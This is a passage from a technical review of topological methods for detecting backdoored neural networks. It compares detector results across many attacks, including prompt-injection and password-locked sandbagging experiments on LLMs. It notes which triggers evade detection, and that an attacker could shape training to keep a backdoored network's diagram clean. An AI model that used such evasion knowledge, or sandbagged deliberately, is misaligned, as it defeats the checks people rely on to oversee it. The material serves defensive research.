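A single loop can change maximum persistence, but mean death time drops clearly only when correlations rise throughout the network. In a network of 1,000 neurons, the ten neurons correlated at 0.9 in the earlier example can alter at most nine of the 999 component deaths. If those nine death times fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the mean falls by less than 0.004.

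The number of triangles grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For the 1,496 neurons that Zheng and colleagues used in their timing tests, the full construction has 558,013,236 points, edges and triangles. The matrix reduction took an average of 28 seconds, with a standard deviation of 46 seconds, on one core of a machine with 250 GB of memory. They saved time by first finding the latest death with Ripser, a standard program for persistent homology, and dropping all edges longer than that value. A network with 10,000 neurons would have about 167 billion triangles, so analyzing a large network requires sampling its neurons.

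Zheng and colleagues wrote their own code to recover the loops, because Ripser outputs each loop's birth and death but not the neurons that form it. Many different cycles can represent the same point in the persistence diagram, and their code returns one of them. The point is evidence that a loop exists, but a picture of that loop running from a shallow layer to a deep one is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because another cycle for the same point might take a different route.

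### How far a diagram can move

Two diagrams usually contain different numbers of points, so comparing them requires a rule for matching. Each point pairs with either a point in the other diagram or the diagonal. The move between two paired points is the change in birth or in death, whichever is larger, and the move to the diagonal is half the point's persistence. The bottleneck distance is the largest move in the pairing that makes the largest move as small as possible.

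Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved the main result about this distance. If f and g are two ways of assigning entry thresholds and D(f) and D(g) are their diagrams, then

d_B( D(f), D(g) ) ≤ max |f − g|

A triangle's threshold equals the threshold of its longest edge, so it cannot change by more than the largest change in any edge's threshold. If no correlation changes by more than 0.05, no point in the diagram needs to move by more than 0.05.

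The distance 1 − ρ is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. If one neuron is proportional to the sum of two independent neurons, it is at distance 0.29 from each of them, but they are at distance 1 from each other. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, treat stability for metric spaces, but that version isn't needed for correlations. The theorem in *Notes on an Elementary Proof for the Stability of Persistence Diagrams* (2021) covers any thresholds on a finite set of simplices, provided no simplex enters before its sides.

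Stability protects the diagram against small errors in the correlations, but it also limits what the diagram can reveal. Removing the four-neuron loop, which has a persistence of 0.3, requires changing some correlation by at least 0.15. If planting a backdoor in a network without lasting loops changes no correlation by more than 0.05, it cannot create a loop with persistence above 0.1.

A large change in correlation can alter the diagram even if it affects only a few pairs. Raising the correlation across a single diagonal of the ring from 0.3 to 0.6 destroys the loop. In a large network, the same change would barely change the Frobenius norm.

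Some features are better protected than others against small changes in the correlations. Mean death time shifts by at most the largest change in any correlation, and maximum persistence by at most twice that. The mean persistence of all loops has no such bound, because a tiny change can add many short-lived loops and pull the average down.

### Is this "higher-order" information?

Zheng and colleagues write that topological tools capture higher-order dependencies between neurons. This is fair in the sense that a loop is a pattern across many pairs of neurons, which no single correlation reveals. But the filtration uses only pairwise correlations, so two networks with the same correlation matrix always have the same persistence diagram.

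In statistics, "higher-order" usually means something stronger. According to *Higher-Order Interactions and Their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence beyond Shannon-Information* (2022), a graph cannot represent a system with higher-order interactions, because some links connect more than two variables at once. A variant of the earlier example, in which a neuron depended on a combination of two others, shows the difference. Let X and Y be independent neurons that each take the values +1 and −1 half the time, and let Z = XY. Four equally likely cases arise:

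| X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two of these neurons determine the third, but all three pairwise correlations are zero. The average of XZ is the average of X²Y, which equals the average of Y, or zero. The average of YZ is zero for the same reason, and the average of XY is zero because X and Y are independent. All three distances are therefore 1, and the diagram is identical to that of three unrelated neurons.

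Giusti and colleagues describe a similar case from neuroscience. Three brain regions may be active two at a time, in rotation, or all three at once. All pairs are strongly correlated in both cases. Filling every triangle whose edges are present does not distinguish the cases because, they write, the result "encodes the same information as the underlying graph". The alternative they describe, the concurrence complex, fills a triangle only if all three regions were active at the same time. It would leave the triangle open in the first case and fill it in the second.

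Other methods measure the joint behaviour of three variables directly. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) looks for real three-way interactions in triples of variables that are all linked in pairs. It ranks the triples by O-information, which measures how much the variables reveal together that they do not reveal separately. The drawback is the large number of triples, about 166 million for 1,000 neurons.

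Pairwise correlations may often be enough to detect backdoors. *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) warns that complexes built from correlations can miss information in the joint distribution, but cites evidence that pairwise interactions dominate brain activity. Many backdoors send every triggered image to one target class, which directly correlates the trigger detector with the output for that class. The correlations cancel completely only under special rules, such as one that reverses the answer whenever the trigger is present.

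### A backdoor built by hand

Zheng and colleagues use a rule of this kind to prove that a backdoor can change the diagram. They build two tiny networks, each with two hidden layers of four neurons that output 0 or 1. Two input coordinates matter. The sign of the first gives the true class, and the second is positive when the trigger is present. The inputs form four equally common clusters, one for each combination of class and trigger status, so half the inputs carry the trigger.

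In the clean network, every hidden neuron detects either a positive or a negative first coordinate. This gives two groups of four identical neurons, with a correlation of −1 between the groups, and no loop persists.

In the first layer of the backdoored network, neuron A fires when the first coordinate is positive, neuron B fires when the trigger is present, and two other neurons fire in the opposite cases. The second layer has one neuron for each combination, such as "A and B". The network answers correctly without the trigger and gives the opposite answer when the trigger is present. Its output is therefore the product from the previous example, which is uncorrelated with either A or B. The rule is visible in the hidden layers only because the second layer computes each combination in a separate neuron.

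The Pearson correlations produce a loop in three steps:

1. A second-layer neuron has a correlation of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each of its two ingredients. At a threshold of 0.42, these links form a ring of all eight neurons.
2. A and B are uncorrelated, as are the other such pairs in the first layer. Their edges appear at 1 and cut off the corners of the ring but leave the hole open.
3. Second-layer neurons have a correlation of −1/3 with one another. Their edges appear at 1.33 and fill the hole.

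The loop's persistence is 0.91. Zheng and colleagues state that the bottleneck distance between the two diagrams is at least 0.9, which matches the loop's persistence. The clean diagram has no lasting loop, so the point representing the loop must pair with the diagonal, at a distance of half its persistence. By their own definition, the bottleneck distance is therefore about 0.46, which is still a clear difference between the diagrams.

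How negative correlations are treated has a large effect here. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) uses the distance 1 − |ρ|. With that distance, the backdoored network has three loops, each with a persistence of only 0.24. Some researchers also stop the filtration before it includes negative correlations. *Emergent topological structure in spontaneous brain-organoid activity* (2026), a study of lab-grown brain tissue, uses 1 − ρ but stops at a threshold of 1. The backdoored network's eight-neuron loop would not yet have filled at that threshold.

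Zheng and colleagues present the construction as a proof of feasibility that need not resemble real poisoned data. The loop appears because the network combines two independent features. A clean network would have the same loop if its task required the same combination, so the construction does not show that such a loop is specific to backdoors.

The loop also depends on the triggered inputs. On clean inputs alone, B is practically always 0, its opposite is always 1, and the two second-layer neurons that require B stay at 0. Correlations are undefined for constant neurons, which leaves only the other four. These form two pairs of identical neurons, with one pair the opposite of the other, so the loop disappears.

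### How many inputs the guarantee requires

The bound that Zheng and colleagues prove for errors in the correlations also covers the diagram. For N networks with at most m neurons each, all N estimated diagrams lie within a bottleneck distance ε of the true ones, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each network processes at least

n = 16R⁶ (log N + 2 log m + log(1/δ)) / (r⁴ε²)

independent inputs. R is an upper limit on the measure of joint activity for any pair of neurons and any input. The other constant, r, is a lower limit on each neuron's average joint activity with itself, which for Pearson correlation is its variance.

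The proof first bounds the error in each average, then the resulting error in each correlation. Requiring all m² entries in all N matrices to be accurate at once adds the terms log N and 2 log m. The stability theorem then converts the bound on the correlations into a bound on the diagrams.

With R = 1, r = 0.5, N = 1, m = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires about 430,000 inputs. Lowering r to 0.1 multiplies this number by 625. A neuron that is rarely active has a small variance, so the bound is weakest for networks where a neuron responds only to a rare trigger.

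The formula covers the worst case, so fewer inputs would often be enough. If chance correlations between unrelated neurons follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, about 3,000 independent inputs would keep all 499,500 pairwise correlations below 0.1 with 95% probability. With 200 images, the largest chance correlation would be about a third. An error of that size could hide a loop like the one in the four-neuron example.

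As with single correlations, the guarantee holds only for the kind of input the researcher samples. A defender could run 430,000 clean inputs through the hand-built network, satisfy the theorem's conditions, and still fail to detect the backdoor.

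## What topological features detect, and which attacks they miss

Zheng and colleagues' hand-built example shows only that a backdoor can create a lasting loop. To test whether training produces such loops, they trained 140 ResNet-18 classifiers on MNIST digits, half of them with a backdoor, and compared their persistence diagrams. The two groups differed enough for them to build a detector. Dolatabadi and colleagues later measured loops under eight attacks and two training faults that involve no backdoor. The measure separated backdoored networks from clean ones almost perfectly for some attacks but nearly failed for others.

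### Seventy clean and seventy backdoored networks

All 140 networks processed the same images, namely the poisoned training set with its triggered examples, so any difference comes from the networks themselves.

In backdoored networks, components merged at lower thresholds than in clean networks, which gave a lower mean death time, and the most persistent loop lasted longer. Both differences were significant at the 99% level.

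The two features may have separate causes, since a single loop can raise the maximum persistence but barely affects the mean death time. Zheng and colleagues attribute the longer loops to the backdoor shortcut. They traced the most persistent loops back to their neurons and report that these loops often contain an edge between a shallow and a deep layer in backdoored networks, but hardly ever in clean ones.

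### The detector and its results

A defender has no poisoned training set, so the detector computes its 12 features from pixel-altered copies of a few clean images. Zheng and colleagues first repeated their comparison of the two groups using these copies and again found significant differences in both features.

The first five rows of the table are the collections on which the eight-number correlation baseline scored between 0.55 and 1.00. The last two rows are public networks from TrojAI's first round. The last column gives the highest AUC among Neural Cleanse, DFTND and ULP.

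| Networks | AUC of the topological detector | Accuracy | Best published rival (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.89 ± 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, label-consistent attack | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| ResNet, TrojAI | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
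| DenseNet, TrojAI | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

In the first five rows, a test group has 12 backdoored and 12 clean networks, which makes 144 pairs of one backdoored and one clean network. An AUC of 0.97 therefore means that about four pairs were in the wrong order. Even with such small groups, the lead over the rival methods is far too large to be chance on any of the first four collections.

The detector's accuracy is lower than its AUC might suggest. On the MNIST ResNets, it ranked networks almost perfectly but misclassified about one in eight because its cut-off was in the wrong place. A defender who used that cut-off to accept or reject individual networks would make the same errors.

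The first four collections were also fairly easy. Every backdoored network in them used the same reversed-λ trigger, so the classifier was tested on an attack it had already seen. Zheng and colleagues also discarded networks with weak backdoors, requiring an attack success rate of at least 95% on MNIST and 87% on CIFAR-10. The results therefore don't cover a backdoor that works only half the time, which could still be useful to an attacker.

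The TrojAI networks are a harder test. They classify artificial traffic signs placed on photographs of roads, and each trigger is a randomly generated polygon. The attacker put the trigger on 5% to 50% of the training images, and it makes the network assign images of every class to one target class. The detector's AUC fell to 0.87 on ResNets and 0.69 on DenseNets, where it was no more accurate than ULP. The task, the trigger and the poisoning rate all changed at once, so it is unclear which caused the drop. Zheng and colleagues give no results for InceptionV3, the third architecture in the round. For comparison, Reese and colleagues list an AUC of 0.91 for a method that reconstructs the trigger in TrojAI's June 2020 image round, though the test networks were different.

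The detector also needs many labelled networks to learn from. In the first five collections, it learned from roughly 90 to 110 networks with the same architecture and task as the test networks. A defender with one downloaded network would have to train a similar number, half of them with backdoors, and guess which attack to use.

### Does the detector find shortcuts?

The evidence that the detector works is better than the evidence for why it works. Zheng and colleagues measured the length of an edge as the number of layers it crosses, and compared two sets of edges in the MNIST networks:

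- Among the edges that merge components, they took 1,000 per network, ranked by death time. These were longer on average in backdoored networks (p < 0.001).
- In each of the 500 most persistent loops, they took the longest edge. These were also longer on average in backdoored networks (p = 0.017).

With 70 networks in each group, a p-value of 0.017 corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, the AUC would be about 0.61. This estimate is rough because the clean networks' scores had two peaks and the backdoored networks' scores were skewed.

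The detector must be using something that most backdoored networks share, because it reached an AUC of 0.97 on ResNet-18s trained on MNIST. If it perfectly recognised the ten or so backdoored networks with clearly long edges in their top loops, but could not distinguish the other 60 from clean networks, its AUC would be only 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 0.5, or 0.57. It also has no direct access to edge length, because births and deaths do not show which layers the neurons belong to.

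The count of ten may be too low because this measurement used only triggered images. If every image has the trigger, a trigger detector is always on, and its correlation with deep neurons disappears, as it does on clean images. Some variation remained because the mark appeared in different corners and on different digits. A half-and-half mix of clean and triggered images would have been a better test of the shortcut explanation.

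Changing one pixel usually affects a network much less than replacing the whole image, so when the detector pools all the altered copies, the correlations probably reflect mostly how the network responds to the few clean originals. If backdoored networks still look different, the backdoor has presumably also changed how they process ordinary images. That fits the lower mean death time, which indicates stronger correlations throughout the network.

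Zheng and colleagues compared only clean and backdoored networks, so their results don't show whether the topological features come from the shortcut or just from training on images with the mark. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a control group of networks on images with the same mark placed at random and all labels left correct. These networks would have no reason to link the mark to an answer. If they had the same topological features as backdoored networks, the features would not be evidence of a shortcut.

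### Eight attacks on one architecture

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested these features on the widest range of backdoors. Their CIFAR-10 networks were all ResNet-18s, 70 for each attack and 70 clean, trained with the attack library BackdoorBox. They scored each network by the mean persistence of its five most persistent loops. They report the mean and standard deviation of the scores in each group but no AUC, so the last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures, assuming the scores in each group are normally distributed. The final column is the share of backdoored networks that score above a threshold that only 5% of clean networks exceed.

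| Training | Top-five loop persistence (× 0.1) | Approximate AUC | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 ± 0.25 | – | – |
| WaNet | 1.08 ± 0.36 | 0.58 | 19% |
| Blended | 1.19 ± 0.29 | 0.70 | 23% |
| Physical | 1.27 ± 0.29 | 0.77 | 33% |
| Refool | 1.38 ± 0.38 | 0.80 | 48% |
| ISSBA | 1.55 ± 0.26 | 0.94 | 72% |
| Input-aware | 1.64 ± 0.34 | 0.94 | 76% |
| BadNets | 1.76 ± 0.32 | 0.97 | 87% |
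| Label-consistent | 1.95 ± 0.29 | 0.99 | 97% |

Every attack raised the average, but this measure would miss most networks attacked with WaNet, Blended, physical triggers or Refool. The failure is clearest for WaNet, whose average is only 0.09 above that of the clean networks, a difference that is not significant at the 5% level even with 70 networks per group (p is about 0.09). WaNet's attack success rate was 98.6%, so a weak backdoor does not explain the failure. Blended's difference is highly significant, but its AUC is only 0.70. Its attack success rate was the lowest of the eight attacks, which may have made it harder to detect.

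The order of the scores only partly supports the shortcut explanation. BadNets and the label-consistent attack have the highest scores, and both stamp a fixed patch that a few shallow neurons could recognise. WaNet and Blended, which spread their triggers over the whole image, have the lowest scores. ISSBA does not fit, because it hides faint noise across the image and still scores 0.94.

The AUCs for the ISSBA, input-aware and physical attacks may partly measure differences in training. On ordinary test images, the ISSBA networks had an accuracy of 94.4%, the input-aware ones 93.9% and the physical ones 93.5%, compared with 91.5 ± 0.3% for the clean networks. Poisoning the data is unlikely to improve accuracy by two or three points, so these networks were probably trained differently, perhaps for longer or with other image augmentations. The work on functional networks found that training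 methods alone can change neuron correlations. The BadNets and label-consistent networks were within 0.4 points of the clean ones in accuracy, which makes their results more trustworthy.

Dolatabadi and colleagues do not specify which images they used to compute the correlations in the backdoor study, so it is also uncertain what a defender would need to reproduce these figures. If the images were clean, a defender could compute the same measure, and the high scores would be further evidence that backdoors change how a network processes ordinary images. If some images had triggers, the figures in the table apply to a defender who already knows the trigger.

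These AUCs are for a single number with a fixed direction, whereas the detector of Zheng and colleagues combines 12 numbers and learns from examples. That detector might do better on WaNet if its training set included WaNet networks, because mean death time or another feature could differ where loop persistence does not. Neither study tried this, and neither trained the classifier on one attack and tested it on another, which is the situation a defender is most likely to face.

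### Unlearnable data and gender bias

A useful backdoor detector should respond to backdoors and ignore a network's other peculiarities. Dolatabadi and colleagues instead propose persistent homology as a common tool for finding all kinds of shortcuts, and most of their experiments involve shortcuts with no trigger.

Dolatabadi and colleagues ran one set of experiments on "unlearnable" data. People who don't want others to train networks on their photographs can make the photographs unlearnable by adding faint perturbations before publishing them. A network trained on the altered photographs learns the perturbations, which predict the labels perfectly, and learns little about the pictures. In the experiments, such networks classified all their training images correctly but only 13% to 24% of clean test images.

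The experiment used six unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10, with 70 networks trained on each, first with ResNet-18 and then with DenseNet-121. The measure this time was the mean persistence of all loops. The AUCs were again calculated by assuming normal distributions, and an AUC below 0.5 means that the affected networks tended to score lower than clean ones.

| Training data | ResNet-18 (× 0.01) | AUC | DenseNet-121 (× 0.01) | AUC |
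|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.19 ± 0.50 | – | 2.70 ± 0.30 | – |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 2.84 ± 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.38 ± 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Shortcut noise | 3.10 ± 0.69 | 0.86 | 2.51 ± 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Neural tangent attack | 3.32 ± 0.62 | 0.92 | 2.51 ± 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 3.80 ± 0.77 | 0.96 | 2.89 ± 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Autoregressive noise | 3.86 ± 0.67 | 0.98 | 2.96 ± 0.30 | 0.73 |
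| Error-minimising noise | 4.39 ± 0.90 | 0.98 | 2.41 ± 0.24 | 0.23 |

On ResNet-18, all six datasets made loops last longer, in most cases by enough to separate the groups well. On DenseNet-121, four of the six made loops disappear sooner. Error-minimising noise caused the largest increase in loop lifetime on ResNet-18 but a clear decrease on DenseNet-121. A detector based on the ResNet results, which treated long-lived loops as a sign of a shortcut, would therefore classify most of the affected DenseNets as unusually clean.

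In the conference version, Dolatabadi and colleagues interpret longer-lived loops as a sign that the network is overconfident in its shortcut paths, but the four DenseNet results do not fit this interpretation. The reversal may have occurred because many new short-lived loops pulled the mean lifetime down. The backdoor study avoided this problem by using the five most persistent loops, but it tested only ResNet-18. It is unknown whether backdoors also shift loops in the other direction on DenseNets.

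The Wasserstein distance behaved more consistently. Unlike the bottleneck distance, it counts the total movement needed to turn one persistence diagram into another. Dolatabadi and colleagues compared each network's diagram with that of a randomly chosen clean network. Clean ResNets were 0.44 apart on average, and the six unlearnable groups were between 0.61 and 1.31 from a clean one. Clean DenseNets were 1.98 apart, and the six groups were between 2.16 and 4.75 from a clean one. So the distance was larger for the affected networks in both architectures, even where mean persistence moved in opposite directions.

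The distance also tended to be larger for data that damaged the network more. Retraining only the final layer of the ResNets on clean images restored accuracy to 58% after targeted adversarial poisoning, which gave the smallest distance, but to only 28% after autoregressive noise, which gave the largest.

A defender could use this distance without knowing in advance whether loops become longer or shorter. However, the defender would need at least one clean network of the same architecture, because all the affected ResNets were closer to a clean network than two clean DenseNets were to each other. The distance also detects mild cases poorly, with an approximate AUC of 0.67 for targeted adversarial poisoning on DenseNets. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not report the distance for backdoored networks.

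The other experiments concerned gender bias in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Many more women than men in the collection have blonde hair, for example, so a network can use gender as a cue for hair colour. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained ResNet-18s to predict ten attributes, some in the ordinary way and others with a method that reduces the bias. They trained 100 networks of each kind for blonde hair and 10 of each kind for the other attributes.

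For all ten attributes, the ordinary networks had higher top-five loop persistence than the less biased ones. For blonde hair, the averages were 1.38 ± 0.45 for the ordinary networks and 0.88 ± 0.24 for the less biased ones (on the same scale as in the backdoor table), an approximate AUC of 0.84. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the ordinary networks were right 55% of the time and the less biased ones 78%. The AUCs for the other attributes range from 0.56 for "young" to 0.95 for "heavy makeup", but these are uncertain because there were so few networks. The debiasing method also changes how the network trains, so some of the difference in persistence may come from the method itself rather than the reduction in bias.

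Ordinary networks without a backdoor can score high. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor study, a threshold of 1.40 would flag 5% of clean networks, but the same threshold would flag almost half of the ordinary blonde-hair classifiers. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that the raw measures are not calibrated, so users cannot compare different models directly. A high score could result from a backdoor, a biased dataset or a different task, and the defender would need another method to find out which.

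### Computing cost and the choice of neurons

The running time varies widely, even between networks with the same number of neurons. Zheng and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds for the fastest network they list and about 153 seconds for the slowest. The difference depends mainly on how many edges their program could discard. Some networks had fewer than a million points, edges and triangles left afterward, while others kept them all. Part of the time is spent identifying the neurons in each loop, which a detector doesn't need.

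For larger networks, topological features have to be computed from a subset of neurons. According to *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, using every activation on a whole training set is infeasible because the worst-case computation time grows with the cube of the number of simplices. The paper therefore samples both inputs and neurons. By the stability theorem, sampling inputs changes the topological features little as long as the correlations on the sample are close to those on the full data.

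Sampling neurons is riskier for detecting a backdoor than for predicting a network's error on new data. *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set* (2020) used loops among neurons to predict that error, and relies on high correlations still being present in a random subset of filters. That is reasonable for structure that extends through much of the network, but a backdoor shortcut may involve only a few neurons. Suppose a shortcut in a network of 10,000 neurons joins five shallow neurons to five deep ones, and the detector samples 1,500 neurons at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one neuron from each end is (1 − 0.85⁵)², or about 31%. The same sample would still show a general rise in correlation.

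Choosing the most active neurons could make it even easier to miss a neuron that detects the backdoor trigger. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* counts how often each neuron is the most active. A trigger detector would rarely or never be the most active neuron on clean images, so a sample based on that count would tend to leave it out.

### Replications and newer uses

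Zheng and colleagues released their code, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated their detection experiments or the eight-attack comparison. The evidence for these features therefore comes from two research groups, only one of which measured an AUC directly. Both groups worked with image classifiers, and neither tested an attacker who knows about the detector. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that a training penalty based on topology might prevent backdoors, if researchers can make one fast enough. An attacker who controls training could use a similar penalty to keep a backdoored network's diagram close to a clean one's.

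Recent work applies topological ideas to inputs instead of neurons. *TED++* (2025) follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer to detect whether the input contains a trigger. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) computes persistent homology on the internal representations of language models, including models with a backdoor that makes them deliberately underperform.

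## The shape and neighbourhoods of inputs across layers

The topological detectors of Zheng and colleagues and of Dolatabadi and colleagues treat neurons as points and produce one persistence diagram per network. The rows of the activation matrix, one per input, can also serve as points. Some researchers measure the shape of a whole group of inputs at one layer, while others follow a single input's neighbours from layer to layer.

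### The shape of a cloud of prompts

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* applies persistent homology to point clouds of activations from large language models. Each point is the activation vector of a prompt's last token, typically with 4,096 coordinates, and the distance between points is Euclidean.

The main experiments concern prompt injection, which involves no backdoor. Each of more than 62,000 inputs combines a user's request with a retrieved text, and in the poisoned inputs an attacker has hidden an extra instruction in that text. The experiments cover six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, at five layers each:

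1. Draw 64 random groups of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 groups of 4,096 poisoned ones.
2. Compute the births and deaths of components and loops in each group.
3. Reduce them to 41 numbers. Of these, 35 are the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and quartiles of five quantities, such as component deaths and loop births. The other six are the number, total persistence and entropy of components and of loops. Entropy is high when lifetimes are similar and low when a few dominate.
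4. Drop numbers that correlate above 0.5 with one already kept, and train a logistic regression on 70% of the groups.

The regression classified every remaining group correctly, in all six models and at every layer.

In poisoned groups, components merged at larger distances. There were usually fewer loops, and those formed later and lasted longer. The paper calls this pattern "topological compression" because the structure is simpler, although the points are farther apart. In Mistral 7B, clean groups had 119 to 166 more loops than poisoned ones from layer 8 onwards. But in the largest model, LLaMA3 70B, poisoned groups had fewer loops than clean ones at some layers and more at others, and in the smallest, Phi3-mini, they had more at layer 32.

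Much of the signal comes from connected components. In Mistral 7B, their mean death threshold was the most important feature at every layer. This threshold equals the average link length in the shortest tree that connects all the points, so it mainly measures how spread out they are. The loop statistics correlated strongly with it and may add little. The paper compares its summaries only with linear classifiers, which leaves open whether a simpler measure of spread, such as the average distance to the nearest neighbour, might have worked as well.

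### Classifying groups and classifying single prompts

The linear classifiers were also very accurate. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups, had an accuracy of 0.995 at layer 1 of Mistral 7B and 1.000 at the other four layers. Logistic regression on the raw activations reached 0.870 at layer 1 and at least 0.995 at the other layers. The topological classifier scored 1.000 at all five layers.

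These numbers describe different tasks. The linear classifiers classified one prompt at a time, whereas the topological classifier classified groups of 4,096 prompts, each entirely clean or entirely poisoned. Suppose the mean of a measurement differs by 0.1 standard deviations between clean and poisoned prompts. For single prompts, its AUC is about 0.53. Averaging over 4,096 independent prompts divides the standard deviation by 64, so the group averages differ by 6.4 standard deviations and the AUC rises above 0.9999. A perfect score on groups can therefore come from a difference too small to be much use for classifying single prompts.

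The groups also overlap. Drawing 64 groups of 4,096 takes 262,144 draws per condition, more than four times the number of inputs in the dataset, so nearly every prompt in a test group must also have appeared in a training group.

Smaller groups of 100 prompts were also enough for perfect classification at layers 16 and 32 of Mistral 7B. A defender would still need a batch made up entirely of suspect prompts, and labelled poisoned groups to train the classifier. In ordinary traffic, a few triggered prompts among thousands of clean ones would hardly change the shape of the activation cloud.

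A second analysis in the paper does summarise each prompt. It plots every neuron as a point, with its value in one layer as the first coordinate and its value in the next layer as the second, and measures the loops in this plot. In Mistral 7B, clean prompts had more total loop persistence in the early layers, and poisoned prompts had more from about layer 12. The difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the neurons, so it depends on how neurons are paired across layers. In Phi3-mini, clean prompts had more loop persistence throughout. The paper compares averages over 1,000 prompts of each kind and does not report how well this measure classifies a single prompt.

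### A password that unlocks correct answers

The paper's second setting does involve a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and LLaMA3 8B to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. They wrote 3,347 questions modelled on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question appeared twice in training, once with a password and the right answer and once with no password and a wrong answer. The password is therefore a trigger that restores the model's ability, and the model underperforms by default.

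Logistic regression on the topological summaries again separated the two conditions perfectly in both models. The direction of the difference was less consistent. The table shows the average value with the password minus the average value without it.

| Layer | LLaMA3 8B: loop birth | LLaMA3 8B: number of loops | Mistral 7B: loop birth | Mistral 7B: number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | +3 | −0.01 | +27 |
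| 8 | −0.34 | +28 | −0.19 | +14 |
| 16 | −0.05 | +135 | +0.04 | +11 |
| 24 | −0.12 | +62 | +0.67 | 0 |
| 32 | −0.98 | +28 | +14.65 | +9 |

The paper treats the locked state, without the password, as the counterpart of a poisoned prompt. If the locked state is compressed, loops should form earlier and be more numerous with the password. LLaMA3 follows this pattern at all five layers. In Mistral, however, loops form later with the password from layer 16 onwards, and much later at the last layer. The claim of one signature across both kinds of attack is therefore too strong. A defender also could not rely on triggered inputs being the compressed ones, since in LLaMA3 the inputs without the password look compressed.

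Two omissions in the paper make the perfect classification harder to interpret. The paper describes groups of 4,096 points but does not explain whether, with only 3,347 questions, groups contained repeats or were smaller in this setting. It also reports no control in which the original models were given the same prompts. Adding a password changes a prompt's text, which could shift the last token's activations even in a model without a backdoor.

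### How TED follows one input

TED (topological evolution dynamics) tests inputs one at a time and needs no examples of triggered ones. In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start with a picture of a cat containing a trigger that makes the network classify it as a dog. The early layers respond to shapes and textures, so the picture's activations should start out near those of other cats. They have to end up near those of dogs, because the network classifies the picture as one. The activations for a real dog should be near those of other dogs in most layers.

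TED turns this idea into a score as follows:

1. Collect m trusted inputs from each of the c classes and record their activations at every chosen layer.
2. Feed the new input to the network and note the predicted class.
3. At each layer, sort all c × m trusted inputs by their distance from the new input. Record the rank of the first one that belongs to the predicted class.
4. Put the ranks in order of layer to form the input's trajectory, [K₁, K₂, …, K_N].
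5. Compute the trajectories of the trusted inputs in the same way, leaving each input out of its own ranking. Fit a principal component analysis (PCA) to them, which finds the main ways in which normal trajectories vary.
6. Flag the new input if its trajectory fits this pattern worse than a threshold allows. By default, the threshold rejects 5% of the trusted inputs.

A real dog image might have the rank trajectory 3, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, and the triggered cat image 14, 22, 9, 17, 2, 1. Mo and colleagues use ranks because layers differ in size and scale, so distances can't be compared directly across layers. Despite the word "topological" in its name, TED uses only the order of neighbours and does not compute persistent homology.

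A test based on one layer would be noisy. With ten classes and 20 trusted inputs per class, all ranked by distance from the input being tested, consider an input whose position had nothing to do with its predicted class. The nearest trusted input from that class would have an average rank of 201/21, or about 10 out of 200, but it would rank first a tenth of the time. Combining many layers makes such chance matches matter less.

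### What TED detected

Mo and colleagues designed an attack, SSDT, to defeat earlier detectors that use a single layer. Like the input-aware attack, it gives each image its own trigger, but its backdoor works only on images from one victim class. The training data also includes triggered images from other classes with correct labels. The attack success rate was between 98% and 99.5% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German road signs.

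TED caught every triggered image from the victim class on all three datasets and falsely flagged about 5% of ordinary images. It also flagged 0.9% to 4% of triggered images from other classes, on which the backdoor does not work. The best of four other input-level detectors flagged 47% of such images on CIFAR-10 and 63% on GTSRB. Mo and colleagues count these as false alarms because the network classifies the images correctly. A defender who wants to find out about an attack might still want these images flagged, since they carry a trigger.

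The results on other attacks were good but less uniform:

- Against the input-aware attack, TED caught 91.6% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 98% on GTSRB.
- TaCT puts a fixed patch on images from one victim class. TED caught 95% of its triggered images with false alarms on 0.75% of clean ones on CIFAR-10, and with none on GTSRB.
- On SSDT with larger sets of classes, the AUC was 0.997 for 100 classes of ImageNet and 0.930 for 83 people's faces.
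- For two backdoors in BERT that react to a single word, TED caught 92% and 95% of triggered texts but also flagged about 20% of clean ones.

The BERT models classified tweets as toxic or non-toxic. With only two classes, half of the trusted inputs belong to the predicted class, so even for a badly placed input, the nearest trusted input from that class is at about rank 2. Mo and colleagues therefore recorded the ranks of several neighbours instead of one.

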